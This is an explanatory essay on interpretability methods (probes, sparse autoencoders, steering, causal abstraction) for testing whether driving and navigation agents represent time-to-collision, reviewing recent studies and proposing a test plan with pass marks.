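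The researchers used the CARLA driving simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one respect, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead. They repeated most sets with the object at 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 m. For each layer and distance, they trained a separate linear probe to tell the images apart and tested it on images from a town that was not in its training data.

In the first layers, linear probes for the presence of a pedestrian or a traffic barrel did no better than chance, which supports the point about raw pixels. By the middle to late layers of the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model does, accuracy was almost perfect at 5 to 20 m but lower at 30 to 50 m. Accuracy at the longer distances improved somewhat in the language model but never matched accuracy at 5 to 20 m.

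Part of the drop may come from averaging the activations over all patches of the image, which the researchers did before fitting these probes to save storage. A pedestrian 30 m away fits in a box of 49 × 92 pixels, about 0.2% of the image, so averaging mixes a small signal with a lot of background. Averaging can't explain the whole drop, because the gap between near and far persisted in the language model, where the probe also received the last token's activations, which the researchers did not average.

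These probes detect objects, not their distance, but their results limit what a distance probe could find. A car 50 m away and closing at 20 m/s is 2.5 seconds from impact. A model that barely represents the car's existence is unlikely to estimate its time-to-collision well.

The same images would be convenient for testing distance itself, with the true distance as the probe's target, but they would need to show objects of different sizes. At 30 m, the barrel's box is 43 pixels tall and the pedestrian's is 92. The pedestrian's box would shrink to 43 pixels at about 64 m, so a probe that used only box height would give the same distance for a barrel at 30 m and a pedestrian at 64 m.

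Probes had more trouble reading an object's direction of travel than its presence. In crossing traffic, a pedestrian's heading determines whether a collision is coming. When the researchers averaged over the whole image, none of the models encoded well whether a pedestrian faced left or right. Averaging the left and right parts of the image separately preserved more of the layout, and probes could then read a bicycle's direction at 5 or 10 m in some models. At 20 m and beyond, their accuracy was close to chance. DriveFusionQA showed broadly the same patterns as the general-purpose models, so its extra training on driving had not fixed these weaknesses.

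Theodoridis and colleagues also steered the models with the probes' weights. Pushing the activations towards "no person" made a model leave the person out of its description but still describe the barn, the cornfields and the sky. Similar pushes changed how many barrels were described and which side of the road a pedestrian was said to be walking on. This is fair evidence that the models use these directions when they describe a scene, though driving is a different task.

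### Planners trained on a time-to-collision score

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) examines the internals of two planners that drive from camera images, GTRS and iPad. Both planners consider many candidate paths and pick the one with the best predicted score. GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each part of the score. One head predicts whether TTC stays within a safe bound, another predicts whether the ego vehicle avoids causing a collision, and others cover progress, traffic lights and staying on the road.

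GTRS fails the training-target check described earlier because its developers trained it to predict a TTC score. A feature that affects this score isn't evidence that a driving agent computes TTC without being trained to. The target also only records whether TTC is above a threshold, which a network can learn without representing the difference between 5 and 10 seconds.

Motzkus and Bernhard trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a few active features, on the layer just before the scoring heads. The version they chose for GTRS has 256 features, with 64 active at a time. They then looked for the scenes that activated each feature most strongly and grouped features that tended to be active together.

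Several features responded to a car ahead of the ego vehicle, but they differed in their sensitivity to the car's distance, type and colour. Sensitivity to distance is consistent with a feature that computes distance, but a feature that responds to large cars in the lower middle of the image would show the same sensitivity. Sensitivity to colour is a reason to suspect that a feature responds to the car's appearance, since neither distance nor time-to-collision depends on colour.

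To compare autoencoders, Motzkus and Bernhard also fitted linear probes to the features, using the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and route command as targets. They held out whole recordings for testing, so near copies of a training scene could not inflate the result. They also trained a classifier to identify which recording a scene came from, and subtracted a penalty if it succeeded:

score = 0.5F + 0.5R² − 0.2 max(0, a − a_random)

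F measures how well a probe recovers the route command, R² measures how well another probe recovers speed and acceleration, and a is the accuracy of the recording classifier. If F and R² are both 0.95 and a is 0.3 above chance, the score is 0.95 − 0.06 = 0.89. The classifier must use a different data split from the other probes, because it can only identify recordings that are in its training data.

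The penalty guards against the same problem as the arbitrary episode numbers described earlier. But it is small, lowering the score by at most 0.2 even if the features identify every recording. Reporting the classifier's accuracy separately would be clearer for a distance probe. Speed, acceleration and command are also inputs to the planner, so a high score shows that the autoencoder preserved them but is not evidence about distance.

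### What the "car ahead" features affect

Motzkus and Bernhard next measured how much the "car ahead" features influence each head by replacing one feature at a time with its average value and recording how much the head's output changed. For the paths that the planner rated best, which avoid the car ahead, the features affected every head. For paths likely to run into the car, the features influenced the TTC and collision heads much more strongly. Motzkus and Bernhard take this as confirmation that the model works as intended.

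This is the result one would hope to see, but if a head uses a sigmoid function to keep its output between 0 and 1, the sigmoid could explain some of it. On a safe path, the input to the sigmoid might be 5, and lowering it by 1 changes the output from 0.993 to 0.982. On a risky path, the input might be 0, and the same change lowers the output from 0.50 to 0.27, a drop about 20 times as large. Any feature connected to the head would then seem more influential on risky paths. Running the same comparison on features unrelated to cars would show how much of the effect comes from the sigmoid.

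The candidate paths offer a good way to separate distance from TTC. GTRS computes activations for every path, so a researcher can change only the ego vehicle's planned speed and keep the image fixed, including its cues of size, position and scene type. If the car ahead is 30 m away and travels at 14 m/s, the TTC is 5 seconds for a path at 20 m/s and 10 seconds for a path at 17 m/s. Unlike a feature for distance, a feature for TTC should change between these two paths.

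One of the "car ahead" features, neuron 58, also affected the traffic-light head. A car close in front often means that the ego vehicle is waiting at a junction, so the planner seems to have learned to treat the car as a sign of a traffic light. Because of this scene-type confound, a probe for short gaps could partly detect junctions.

In a final experiment, Motzkus and Bernhard set three features to zero in every scene. They chose neuron 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and neurons 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. They don't describe any of the three as a "car ahead" feature. An independent scorer then rated the paths that the altered planner chose:

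| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| TTC within bound | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

With this small change, the planner also beat the original version without the autoencoder, which scored 0.524 overall.

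This result is weak evidence about time-to-collision (TTC) because progress fell by about a sixth, and a vehicle that covers less ground will usually keep a longer TTC, whatever its network represents. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the new behaviour as more conservative, and suggest that the collision scores may have improved partly because the vehicle stayed on the road more. They do not report suppressing three other features for comparison. Testing whether a feature represents TTC would require comparing paths with equal progress.

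In a simpler experiment on the other planner, iPad, removing the rear camera's image did not change the features at all. An agent that ignores the camera facing a car can't be tracking that car's distance, so this test is worth running before fitting any probe.

### A planner with one camera

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that learns to match recorded paths, with no TTC score among its training targets. Its inputs are one image from a front camera, the ego vehicle's motion over the past four seconds, and a route command (left, right or straight). The planner collects information from the image in a single list of 384 numbers, called the query, and then uses the query to produce 50 candidate paths.

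Distance is still among the training targets. The researchers added an output that predicts a depth map, which gives the distance to each part of the scene, and trained it to match the output of an existing depth-estimation model. A probe that finds distance in the planner's visual features would mostly confirm that this training worked. Finding the distance to a particular car in the query would be more informative, because the depth output does not take the query as input.

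The planner cannot compute TTC to a moving car exactly, because it receives only one image. In the earlier example of an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind another car, TTC is 5 or 30 seconds depending on the other car's speed, but the image and the ego vehicle's past motion can be identical. The planner could instead compute distance divided by the ego vehicle's speed, which is 1.5 seconds in both cases and equals TTC only if the object ahead is stationary.

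A sparse autoencoder trained on the query produced groups of features that matched the route command with 98.3% accuracy and also separated slow from fast driving. The route command and speed are both available in the inputs. To measure how much the image contributed, Gagvani and colleagues combined each of 9,000 images with all three route commands and two past motions (standing still and driving steadily at about 6 m/s). Command and past motion, separately and together, accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The image accounted for 14% on its own and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

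This exposes another confound for agents that sense their own motion. Drivers slow down when something is close in front, so a feature that responds to low speed will also seem to respond to short gaps. Recombining the inputs, as this experiment did, removes the confound. For example, the same image of a parked car 30 m ahead can be paired with a speed of 6 m/s, which gives a TTC of 5 seconds, or with a speed of zero, which gives no TTC. A distance feature should respond equally in both cases.

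### Image edits against steering

Gagvani and colleagues then tested whether features that respond to something in the image also control braking. They used an image-editing model to turn green lights red or to add stop signs or pedestrians, and left the other inputs unchanged. For each feature, they recorded how much the edit changed it and, separately, how much increasing it by hand increased braking in the planned path. If a red light makes the planner brake through certain features, those that rise with the edit should also cause braking when the researchers raise them.

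The two measurements agreed only slightly. The direction matched in 61% of cases, against 50% for guessing. The correlation was 0.172, so one measurement accounts for about 3% of the variance in the other. How strongly the 61% counts as evidence of agreement depends on the number of cases. With 60 cases, guessing would do at least as well about one time in 20.

Some individual features reliably controlled braking. Raising the strongest one, feature 137, increased braking in all 64 scenes tested, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. The poor overall agreement may therefore be partly due to how the comparison was made. An edit changes many features at once and can lower a feature as well as raise it, while the steering only raised one feature at a time. The researchers also steered each feature in the scenes where it was already most active, which may not resemble the edited scenes. Gagvani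 and colleagues call the effects moderate and note that some features that respond to the image have no clear effect on braking.

None of the edits changed the gap to another vehicle. Adding a pedestrian changes presence and distance together, and a red light changes neither. To test distance, the editor would have to move a car further away, which means shrinking it, raising it towards the horizon and filling in the road behind it. A simulator does this exactly and leaves no editing errors for the network to react to. (In one of the failed edits, the editor put the stop sign in an odd place and deleted some parked cars.)

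The evaluation was also open-loop: the planner proposed paths for recorded scenes but never drove, which limits what the steering results show about behaviour. In a moving vehicle, a planner that brakes because of an altered feature will soon receive a new image in which the road ahead is still clear, and may speed up again. In other scenes, a small change in braking could build up over several seconds. Only a closed-loop test, where each action affects the next image, can show which of these happens.

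### Robots that remember their surroundings

Some agents that navigate indoors have even less sensory input. The blind agents that Wijmans and colleagues studied in 2023 had no camera and sensed only their own motion. The collision probe described earlier detected whether such an agent had just hit something. This was an early sign that navigation agents keep useful information in memory, but an agent can register a past collision without ever having estimated how far away the wall was.

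Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) probed a navigation agent in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*. They trained it in simulation and ran it on a real wheeled robot for 262 episodes. The agent receives camera images, estimates of its own position and velocity, and a scan of the distances to surrounding obstacles. It combines these in a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step.

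One probe was trained to use the agent's memory to reconstruct a map of free and occupied space in a 3 × 3 m square around the robot. The maps matched the building well in simulation and on the real robot, even near doors and transparent walls. At the robot's usual top speed of 0.7 m/s, an obstacle at the front edge of the square is about 2 seconds away, so the map covers roughly the range that matters for avoiding a collision.

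Obstacle distance is partly an input here because the scan supplies it, so a good map may show only that the memory retained the latest scan. The large errors in the area the sensors could not see are consistent with this. A better test of computation would check the memory for the current distance to an obstacle that has left the sensors' view, after the robot has moved. The agent would then have to update the old distance using its own motion.

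Another linear probe predicted the position of the robot itself over the next 6 seconds. Using only the memory, it had an average error of 0.77 m in unseen simulated buildings. Adding the goal and the previous action to the probe's input reduced the error to 0.44 m. Janny and colleagues conclude that the memory contains a short-range plan and some knowledge of how the robot moves. Since position and velocity are inputs, the fair comparison is with a forecast that continues the current motion.

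Time-to-collision with a wall can be computed from the distance to the wall and the robot's own future motion. The probes recover each to some extent, but neither tests whether the agent combines them. When the researchers wiped the agent's memory every 3 seconds, its success rate in the real building fell from 100% to 75%. This shows that the agent uses its memory, but not whether it uses any distances stored there, because a wipe also removes the explored route and everything else in memory.

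### Predicting a failure

A probe can be useful without showing whether a network computes distance or time-to-collision. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a probe to warn that a driving network is about to fail. They ran three networks, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, on simulated routes and labelled each moment by whether a failure followed within 2 seconds. Failures included collisions with vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects, as well as running a red light, ignoring a stop sign and leaving the route.

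The three networks keep separate lists of numbers for other road users, the ego vehicle and parts of the map. The probe learns one set of linear weights for each of these three groups and gives every item a risk score ℓ. It then pools the N scores into a single warning:

g = τ log((1/N) Σ exp(ℓ/τ))

Here τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and Liang and colleagues set it to 1. If nine items score 0 and one scores 5, the plain average is 0.5, but this formula gives 2.8, so one dangerous car still produces a high score in heavy traffic. The same formula could help a TTC probe. A single linear probe can't pick out the most urgent of several cars, but if the network keeps a separate list for each car, a linear probe can estimate each car's inverse TTC and the formula can approximate the largest value.

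On DriveTransformer, the probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.833, meaning that a random moment shortly before a failure had an 83.3% chance of scoring higher than a random safe moment. The best of the three other warning systems tested, which detects sudden changes in the network's plans and controls, reached 0.715. But when the threshold allowed false alarms at 5% of safe moments, the two caught similar shares of failures (49.7% for the probe and 50.5% for the other system). The probe's average warning time was slightly longer (0.70 seconds against 0.63, counting missed failures as zero).

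A warning system only needs a signal that can be decoded from the network. It sits outside the network and alerts a driver or a backup system, so it doesn't matter whether the network computed the signal, received it as an input or ignores it when driving. Even a crude proxy, such as high speed near a junction, is acceptable if it keeps predicting failures on new roads. A warning system should therefore be tested on new routes and for false alarms and warning time, as Liang and colleagues did. On 220 new routes, ROC-AUC was between 0.81 and 0.92 for the three networks, and with the original thresholds, false alarms stayed between 2.7% and 6.4%.

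The same result would be poor evidence that DriveTransformer computes TTC. On the new routes, removing the ego vehicle's numbers from the trained probe cut the share of failures it caught from 68% to 41%, while removing those for other road users cut it only to 63%. A probe that relied mainly on the distance to other cars would probably show the opposite pattern. Some information about other cars may have reached the ego vehicle's numbers through attention, so the comparison does not rule TTC out. Liang and colleagues say that finding causes would take interventions.

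Failure within 2 seconds is also a different target from a TTC below 2 seconds. If a car is 1.5 seconds from impact and the agent brakes in time, TTC is short but no failure follows. If the agent hits a car it never detected, a good probe for the agent's own estimate of TTC would give no warning, because the agent had no estimate for that car.

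## When the evidence is enough

After probing the intersection agent, running the controls and altering its activations, a researcher must still decide which claims the results justify. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have proposed standards for such claims, but they disagree on some points that matter for time-to-collision (TTC).

### Three published standards

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property of the input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state them as follows, for a system that performs a given task:

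- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could get the property wrong.

Information and use correspond closely to "decodable" and "used". Misrepresentation is included because a representation should explain failures as well as successes. If an agent brakes in time because its estimate of time-to-collision was correct, it should sometimes crash because the estimate was wrong.

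Some researchers would drop the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) uses its own criteria (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) and considers this one redundant for its purposes. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how different fields use the word "representation", points out that error makes sense only relative to a task or a usable format, such as one that a linear probe can read. If different scenes produce different activations and any function of the activations counts as a readout, some function will give the right TTC for every scene. The agent could then never be wrong about TTC, so its errors are meaningful only after the researcher has settled on a linear probe.

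Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, developed more practical criteria. They trained 25 small transformers on a simple task. Each network saw pairs of numbers x and y related by y = wx, with the same hidden w throughout a sequence, and had to predict the next y. Like TTC in the running example, w is not an input but can be calculated from the inputs. To show that a network uses w, they required four things:

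1. A probe can recover w from the activations.
2. Networks that encode w better also perform better.
3. w accounts for nearly all the variance in some of the activations.
4. Changing w in the activations changes the output as the formula predicts.

They treat the first two as correlational evidence, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence. The fourth was by far the hardest to meet. When they tried to make each of the 25 networks behave as if w were 0.5, the intervention succeeded in 4, partly succeeded in 5 and failed in 16.

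They then applied the criteria to transformers that predict the motion of a mass on a spring. Three numerical methods could make this prediction, and each uses its own intermediate quantity. The matrix exponential gives the exact next position and velocity in one multiplication, while the linear multistep and Taylor methods are approximations that work well only for short time steps.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
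|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² of a probe | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the intervention | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

If Kantamneni and colleagues had tested only the Taylor method, they might have concluded that the networks used it. To check, they built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. The two rival quantities scored about as well there as in the real networks, so their scores could be by-products. (With friction added to the spring, no method explained more than 16% of the variance, and they warn against generalising.)

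For driving, the linear fit on the true distance and closing speed described earlier does the same job.

The third criterion does not carry over well to the intersection agent, whose pooled ego vector summarises up to 15 vehicles. One car's TTC could hardly account for most of that vector's variance, even if the agent relied on it. Meeting the second criterion is weak evidence, because many things improve together as an agent trains.

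Causal abstraction, the standard that Geiger and colleagues defend, starts from an explicit algorithm, such as "calculate TTC, then brake if it is below 4 seconds". Let L be the network, H the algorithm, i an intervention on the network and ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm. A function τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. The network implements the algorithm if

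τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention that has a match. In other words, copying a TTC of 2.5 seconds into the network must have the same result as writing 2.5 into the algorithm. Trained networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the share of interchanges that come out as predicted.

None of these standards, as stated, includes a comparison with an untrained network, so meeting them cannot establish that an agent *computes* TTC in the sense used here. An agent that received TTC as an input could meet all of Harding's criteria.

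### Testing for misrepresentation

In most scenes, a good probe's reading is close to the true time-to-collision. Only scenes where the two differ can show which one the agent's braking follows.

Suppose the agent normally brakes when TTC is below 4 seconds. The researcher generates many one-car scenes not used to fit the probe and keeps those in which the probe reads about 3 seconds but the true TTC is about 8. The researcher also keeps two comparison groups, one in which both numbers are about 3 and one in which both are about 8. For each scene, the researcher records the agent's preference for braking, which is the value of SLOWER minus the value of FASTER.

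Suppose, using invented numbers, that this preference averages +1.0 when the probe's reading and the true time are both 3 seconds, and −1.0 when both are 8. If it averages +0.8 in the mismatched scenes, where the probe reads 3 but the true time is 8, the agent behaves as if the car were 3 seconds away, and the probe's reading predicts its behaviour better than the true time does. If it averages −0.9, the agent acts on the true time, so either only the probe is mistaken or the agent does not use what the probe reads.

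The opposite error gives a second prediction. When the probe reads 8 seconds and the true time-to-collision (TTC) is 3 seconds, the agent should carry on and sometimes crash. If wrong TTC estimates cause this agent's crashes, the crashes should be concentrated in such scenes.

An agent that tracks only distance can pass this test. A car 24 m away with a closing speed of 3 m/s has a TTC of 8 seconds, but a probe that divides distance by the usual 8 m/s, as described earlier, will read 3 seconds. An agent that brakes whenever a car is within 25 m will brake here, as a 3-second reading would lead us to expect. The error is in the probe, which has converted a correctly registered distance into the wrong number of seconds.

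Geiger and colleagues discuss the general problem. If a network follows an algorithm except for a few errors, it also perfectly follows another algorithm that has those errors built in. Calling them errors means preferring the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well, and that preference needs a justification, such as better predictions in new situations.

The researcher should check whether a rival quantity, such as distance divided by the usual speed, predicts the wrong readings. If a car is 64 m away and closing at the usual speed of 8 m/s, time-to-collision and this rival are both 8 seconds, so the rival can't explain a reading of 3 seconds. Scenes at other distances where the two quantities differ are more informative.

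The probe might also be detecting the agent's decision to brake, so the earlier check on scenes where the agent always chose SLOWER should come first.

Finally, an unusual heading might affect the reading and the action by separate routes. To test this, the researcher can use an interchange to correct the reading to 8 seconds. If the agent still brakes, the wrong reading probably didn't cause the braking, unless a later layer holds a backup copy.

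### A flexible enough map fits any algorithm

The main objection to causal abstraction concerns τ, the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if τ can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm for the task it performs.

The two most important of their five assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. The others are that the inputs are countable, that the network has enough neurons to lay out the algorithm, and that it solves the task. Under these assumptions, the map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the scene from the activations, calculates TTC itself and stores the result as a separate number. When the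 researcher changes that number, running the map backwards gives activations that make the decoder output whatever the algorithm prescribes. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, even if it never calculates TTC.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this problem also arises in practice. They tested Pythia language models on sentences like the Mary and John examples described earlier. With a non-linear map, interchanges matched the algorithm 100% of the time in models with random weights. The match was also good in fully trained models that were too small to have learned the task. A larger model began to learn the task only at about training step 3,000, but with an eight-layer map, interchanges matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every step, including before training.

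One reply is to fix the type of map in advance. In the same experiment, a linear map's score stayed low at first and rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map where there is reason to think that the network stores the quantity linearly. They also note that their linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task, and that some networks store information non-linearly, which a linear map will miss.

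Fixing the map in advance still helps, because otherwise a researcher can keep adding layers to it until the algorithm fits. A linear map is a reasonable choice for the intersection agent, provided the researcher runs the same search on untrained copies of the agent.

In a different reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that the network does, in a minimal sense, implement all these algorithms, but deny that every implementation explains what the network does. A good explanation should predict behaviour in untested circumstances. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this, since their non-linear map failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences.

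But their maps did work on new examples of the kind they were trained on, so an ordinary held-out set is too easy a test. The test scenes have to differ from the training scenes in some way that doesn't matter to the algorithm. For example, the researcher could fit the map on cars from the left at 6 to 10 m/s, then test it on cars from the right at 3 to 15 m/s. If the agent uses one TTC calculation for all cars, the map should still work. If the map fails, the agent may have a separate calculation for each side, which the researcher can check by refitting the map.

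Before intervening on the network, the researcher should also check that the proposed algorithm gives the same outputs as the network, because the proof covers only algorithms that do. If the agent brakes for a car that is 30 m away and approaching at 20 m/s, the rule "brake when a car is within 15 m" is wrong, however well a map can be made to fit it.

### Several mechanisms can fit the same network

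Even with strict rules for matching, more than one explanation may fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logic functions and searched systematically for explanations. One of these functions was XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to calculate XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to look separately for "first without second" and "second without first".

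One network with two hidden layers of three units contained 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each sub-network had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. Testing two candidate algorithms with interchanges produced 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but the effect leveled off after four functions. These are toy networks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large ones might behave differently, but they think anyone who believes the problem disappears with size should have to show it.

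They also consider whether it matters that there are several explanations. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept several, as long as they all work. It matters for Dahra's question when two explanations give different answers about time-to-collision, and such a pair is easy to construct.

Let d be the gap and c the closing speed. An agent that brakes at a TTC below 4 seconds brakes when d/c < 4. For an approaching car, that is the same as

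4c − d > 0

so the agent never has to divide. It would brake at exactly the right moments without representing TTC anywhere. Kantamneni and colleagues give a similar example for their first task, where a network can predict y correctly without ever calculating w.

No test that looks only at when the agent brakes can tell these two mechanisms apart, including the crossed interchanges described earlier. The activations can, because 4c − d varies among scenes with the same TTC:

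| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | TTC (s) | 4c − d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 10 | −18 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 10 | −9 |
| 30 | 12 | 2.5 | +18 |
| 15 | 6 | 2.5 | +9 |

The probe control that removes the separate effects of distance (d) and closing speed (c) also detects when the agent computes 4c − d instead of time-to-collision, since 4c − d is a weighted sum of the two. The difference doesn't matter for predicting when this agent brakes, but it might matter for an agent that also has to choose between a car 5 seconds away and another 10 seconds away.

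### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

An agent's skill at avoiding collisions isn't enough to show that it has some grasp of time-to-collision. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from astronomy where a similar inference fails.

"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position, which it did with an R² above 0.9999. The paper then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. If the network had already learned this law from the orbits, that small amount of training should have been enough for it to predict the force accurately.

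The network's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions, and ran it on five samples of solar systems. It returned a different nonsensical formula for each. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and did not depend on distance. When they trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

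The network could predict orbits without learning Newton's law of gravitation because orbits are regular. Kepler described them as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Ordinary traffic is also regular, so if nearly all cars travel at 8 m/s, an agent can learn when to brake for them without learning when to brake for a car at 20 m/s.

Vafa and colleagues tested how the network adapts to a new task but did not probe its activations. A linear probe might have found something related to force that the further training failed to use. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, describes the reason for the failure as unclear and makes it the central question. The original study is therefore a strong warning against inferring from performance that a network computes a quantity, but weaker evidence that the quantity is absent.

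Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a network may instead learn just enough about the board for the task it was trained on. They took networks trained on lists of moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but even then they frequently implied the right set of legal moves. By analogy, the intersection agent may represent just enough about the traffic to tell whether it is safe to go.

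The same method would be a useful extra test for driving. The researcher could retrain the agent to output time-to-collision, using only about a hundred scenes, and train an untrained copy the same way. If the retrained agent does no better than the copy on new scenes, the original agent probably had no time-to-collision estimate in a readily usable form.

### The least evidence for each claim

The table sets out the minimum evidence for each claim about TTC, and a result that would refute it.

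| Claim | Least evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| TTC is decodable | A linear probe predicts TTC in held-out episodes, with errors small enough to be useful for braking | The probe fails, although the same probe succeeds on a network trained to output TTC |
| The agent computes TTC | The probe does clearly better on the trained agent than on the raw inputs and on every untrained copy | The raw inputs or the untrained copies do about as well |
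| The agent uses TTC | Changing the represented TTC changes the preference for braking in the right direction, and by more than random changes do | Changing it has no such effect, and later layers contain no backup copy |
| The quantity is TTC, not distance or a rule of thumb | In crossed scenes, TTC predicts the probe's readings, the agent's actions and the results of interchanges better than any rival does | A rival predicts them equally well or better |

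The refutation for "decodable" covers only linear forms of TTC.

The last claim is always relative to the alternative explanations the researcher thought of. Evidence can support the claim that time-to-collision (TTC) predicts this agent better than distance, closing speed, expansion rate or a box on the map, but as the XOR networks show, that doesn't establish that the agent represents TTC and that nothing else would explain the results.

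### A plan for the intersection agent

The agent in the running example trains on cars that enter at about 8 m/s, so learning TTC would help it little. If every test fails, the researcher won't know whether the method is faulty or the agent didn't learn TTC because of the traffic. It is therefore worth training two sets of five agents, one in the default traffic and one in traffic where speeds range from 3 to 15 m/s, which should make TTC much more useful. If only the second set passes, the method works and the default agents probably use something simpler.

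Before testing, the researcher writes down the choices that could otherwise be adjusted to suit the results: absolute coordinates, a varying ego position, one other car, the pooled ego vector, a linear probe and inverse TTC as the target. The researcher also lists the rival explanations. The researcher can practise on a spare agent, left out of the final results, and use it to check that the pass marks are realistic.

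The researcher can make the first measurement without a probe. The ego vehicle drives at 9 m/s behind another car, with the gap set to 8, 16, 24 and 32 m in turn. At each gap, the researcher raises the closing speed until the agent switches to SLOWER. An agent that brakes at a TTC of 4 seconds will switch at closing speeds of 2, 4, 6 and 8 m/s, respectively. An agent that brakes within 15 m will brake at every closing speed when the gap is 8 m and at none when it is 16 m or more.

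These pass marks are suggestions. An agent has to pass every test listed for a claim, and a claim about a set of five agents requires at least four of them to pass.

| Claim | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Probe on held-out episodes | Average error of at most 0.5 s for TTCs of 1 to 4 s |
| Computed | Comparison with the raw inputs and 100 untrained copies | R² at least 0.10 higher than the best of them |
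| Used | Steering the represented TTC up and down | Right direction in 80% of scenes, and a larger average effect than 95 of 100 random directions |
| Used | 40 scenes in which the probe reads 3 s and the truth is 8 s | Braking preference closer to that of the 3 s group in at least 28 |
| TTC, not a rival | Gap and closing speed at which the agent starts to brake | TTC at that point varies by at most 20% either side of its average |
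| TTC, not a rival | Probe for what distance, closing speed and the chosen action leave unexplained | R² of at least 0.20, and higher than in every untrained copy |
| TTC, not a rival | The three kinds of crossed interchange | At least 80% of actions as predicted, in each kind separately |

Some of these numbers were chosen for specific reasons. At 8 m/s, an error of 0.5 seconds is 4 m, which is less than a car's length. The margin of 0.10 is required because a trained agent can beat every untrained copy by a trivial amount. If each of the 40 mismatched scenes were a coin toss, 28 or more would come out right less than 1% of the time.

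Each kind of interchange needs its own score, because an intervention that does nothing would still get 67% of the actions right overall, while getting every action wrong in one of the three kinds. In the other two, TTC predicts that the agent will not brake, and it wasn't going to brake anyway. The scenes assume that the agent starts to brake at a TTC of 4 seconds. If it actually starts at 2 seconds, doubling all the closing speeds halves every TTC and keeps the predictions the same.

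The wording of the result should follow the table. If an agent passes the tests for "computed" but fails those for "used", the researcher can report that the agent computes TTC, or something that closely tracks it, but that there is no good evidence the agent acts on it. If the agent passes every test except the one on what distance and closing speed leave unexplained, a weighted sum such as 4c − d is the more likely explanation. If 27 of the 40 mismatched scenes go the right way, the agent has failed that test. The researcher can collect a new, larger set of scenes, with a new pass mark fixed beforehand, but can't lower the old mark to 27.
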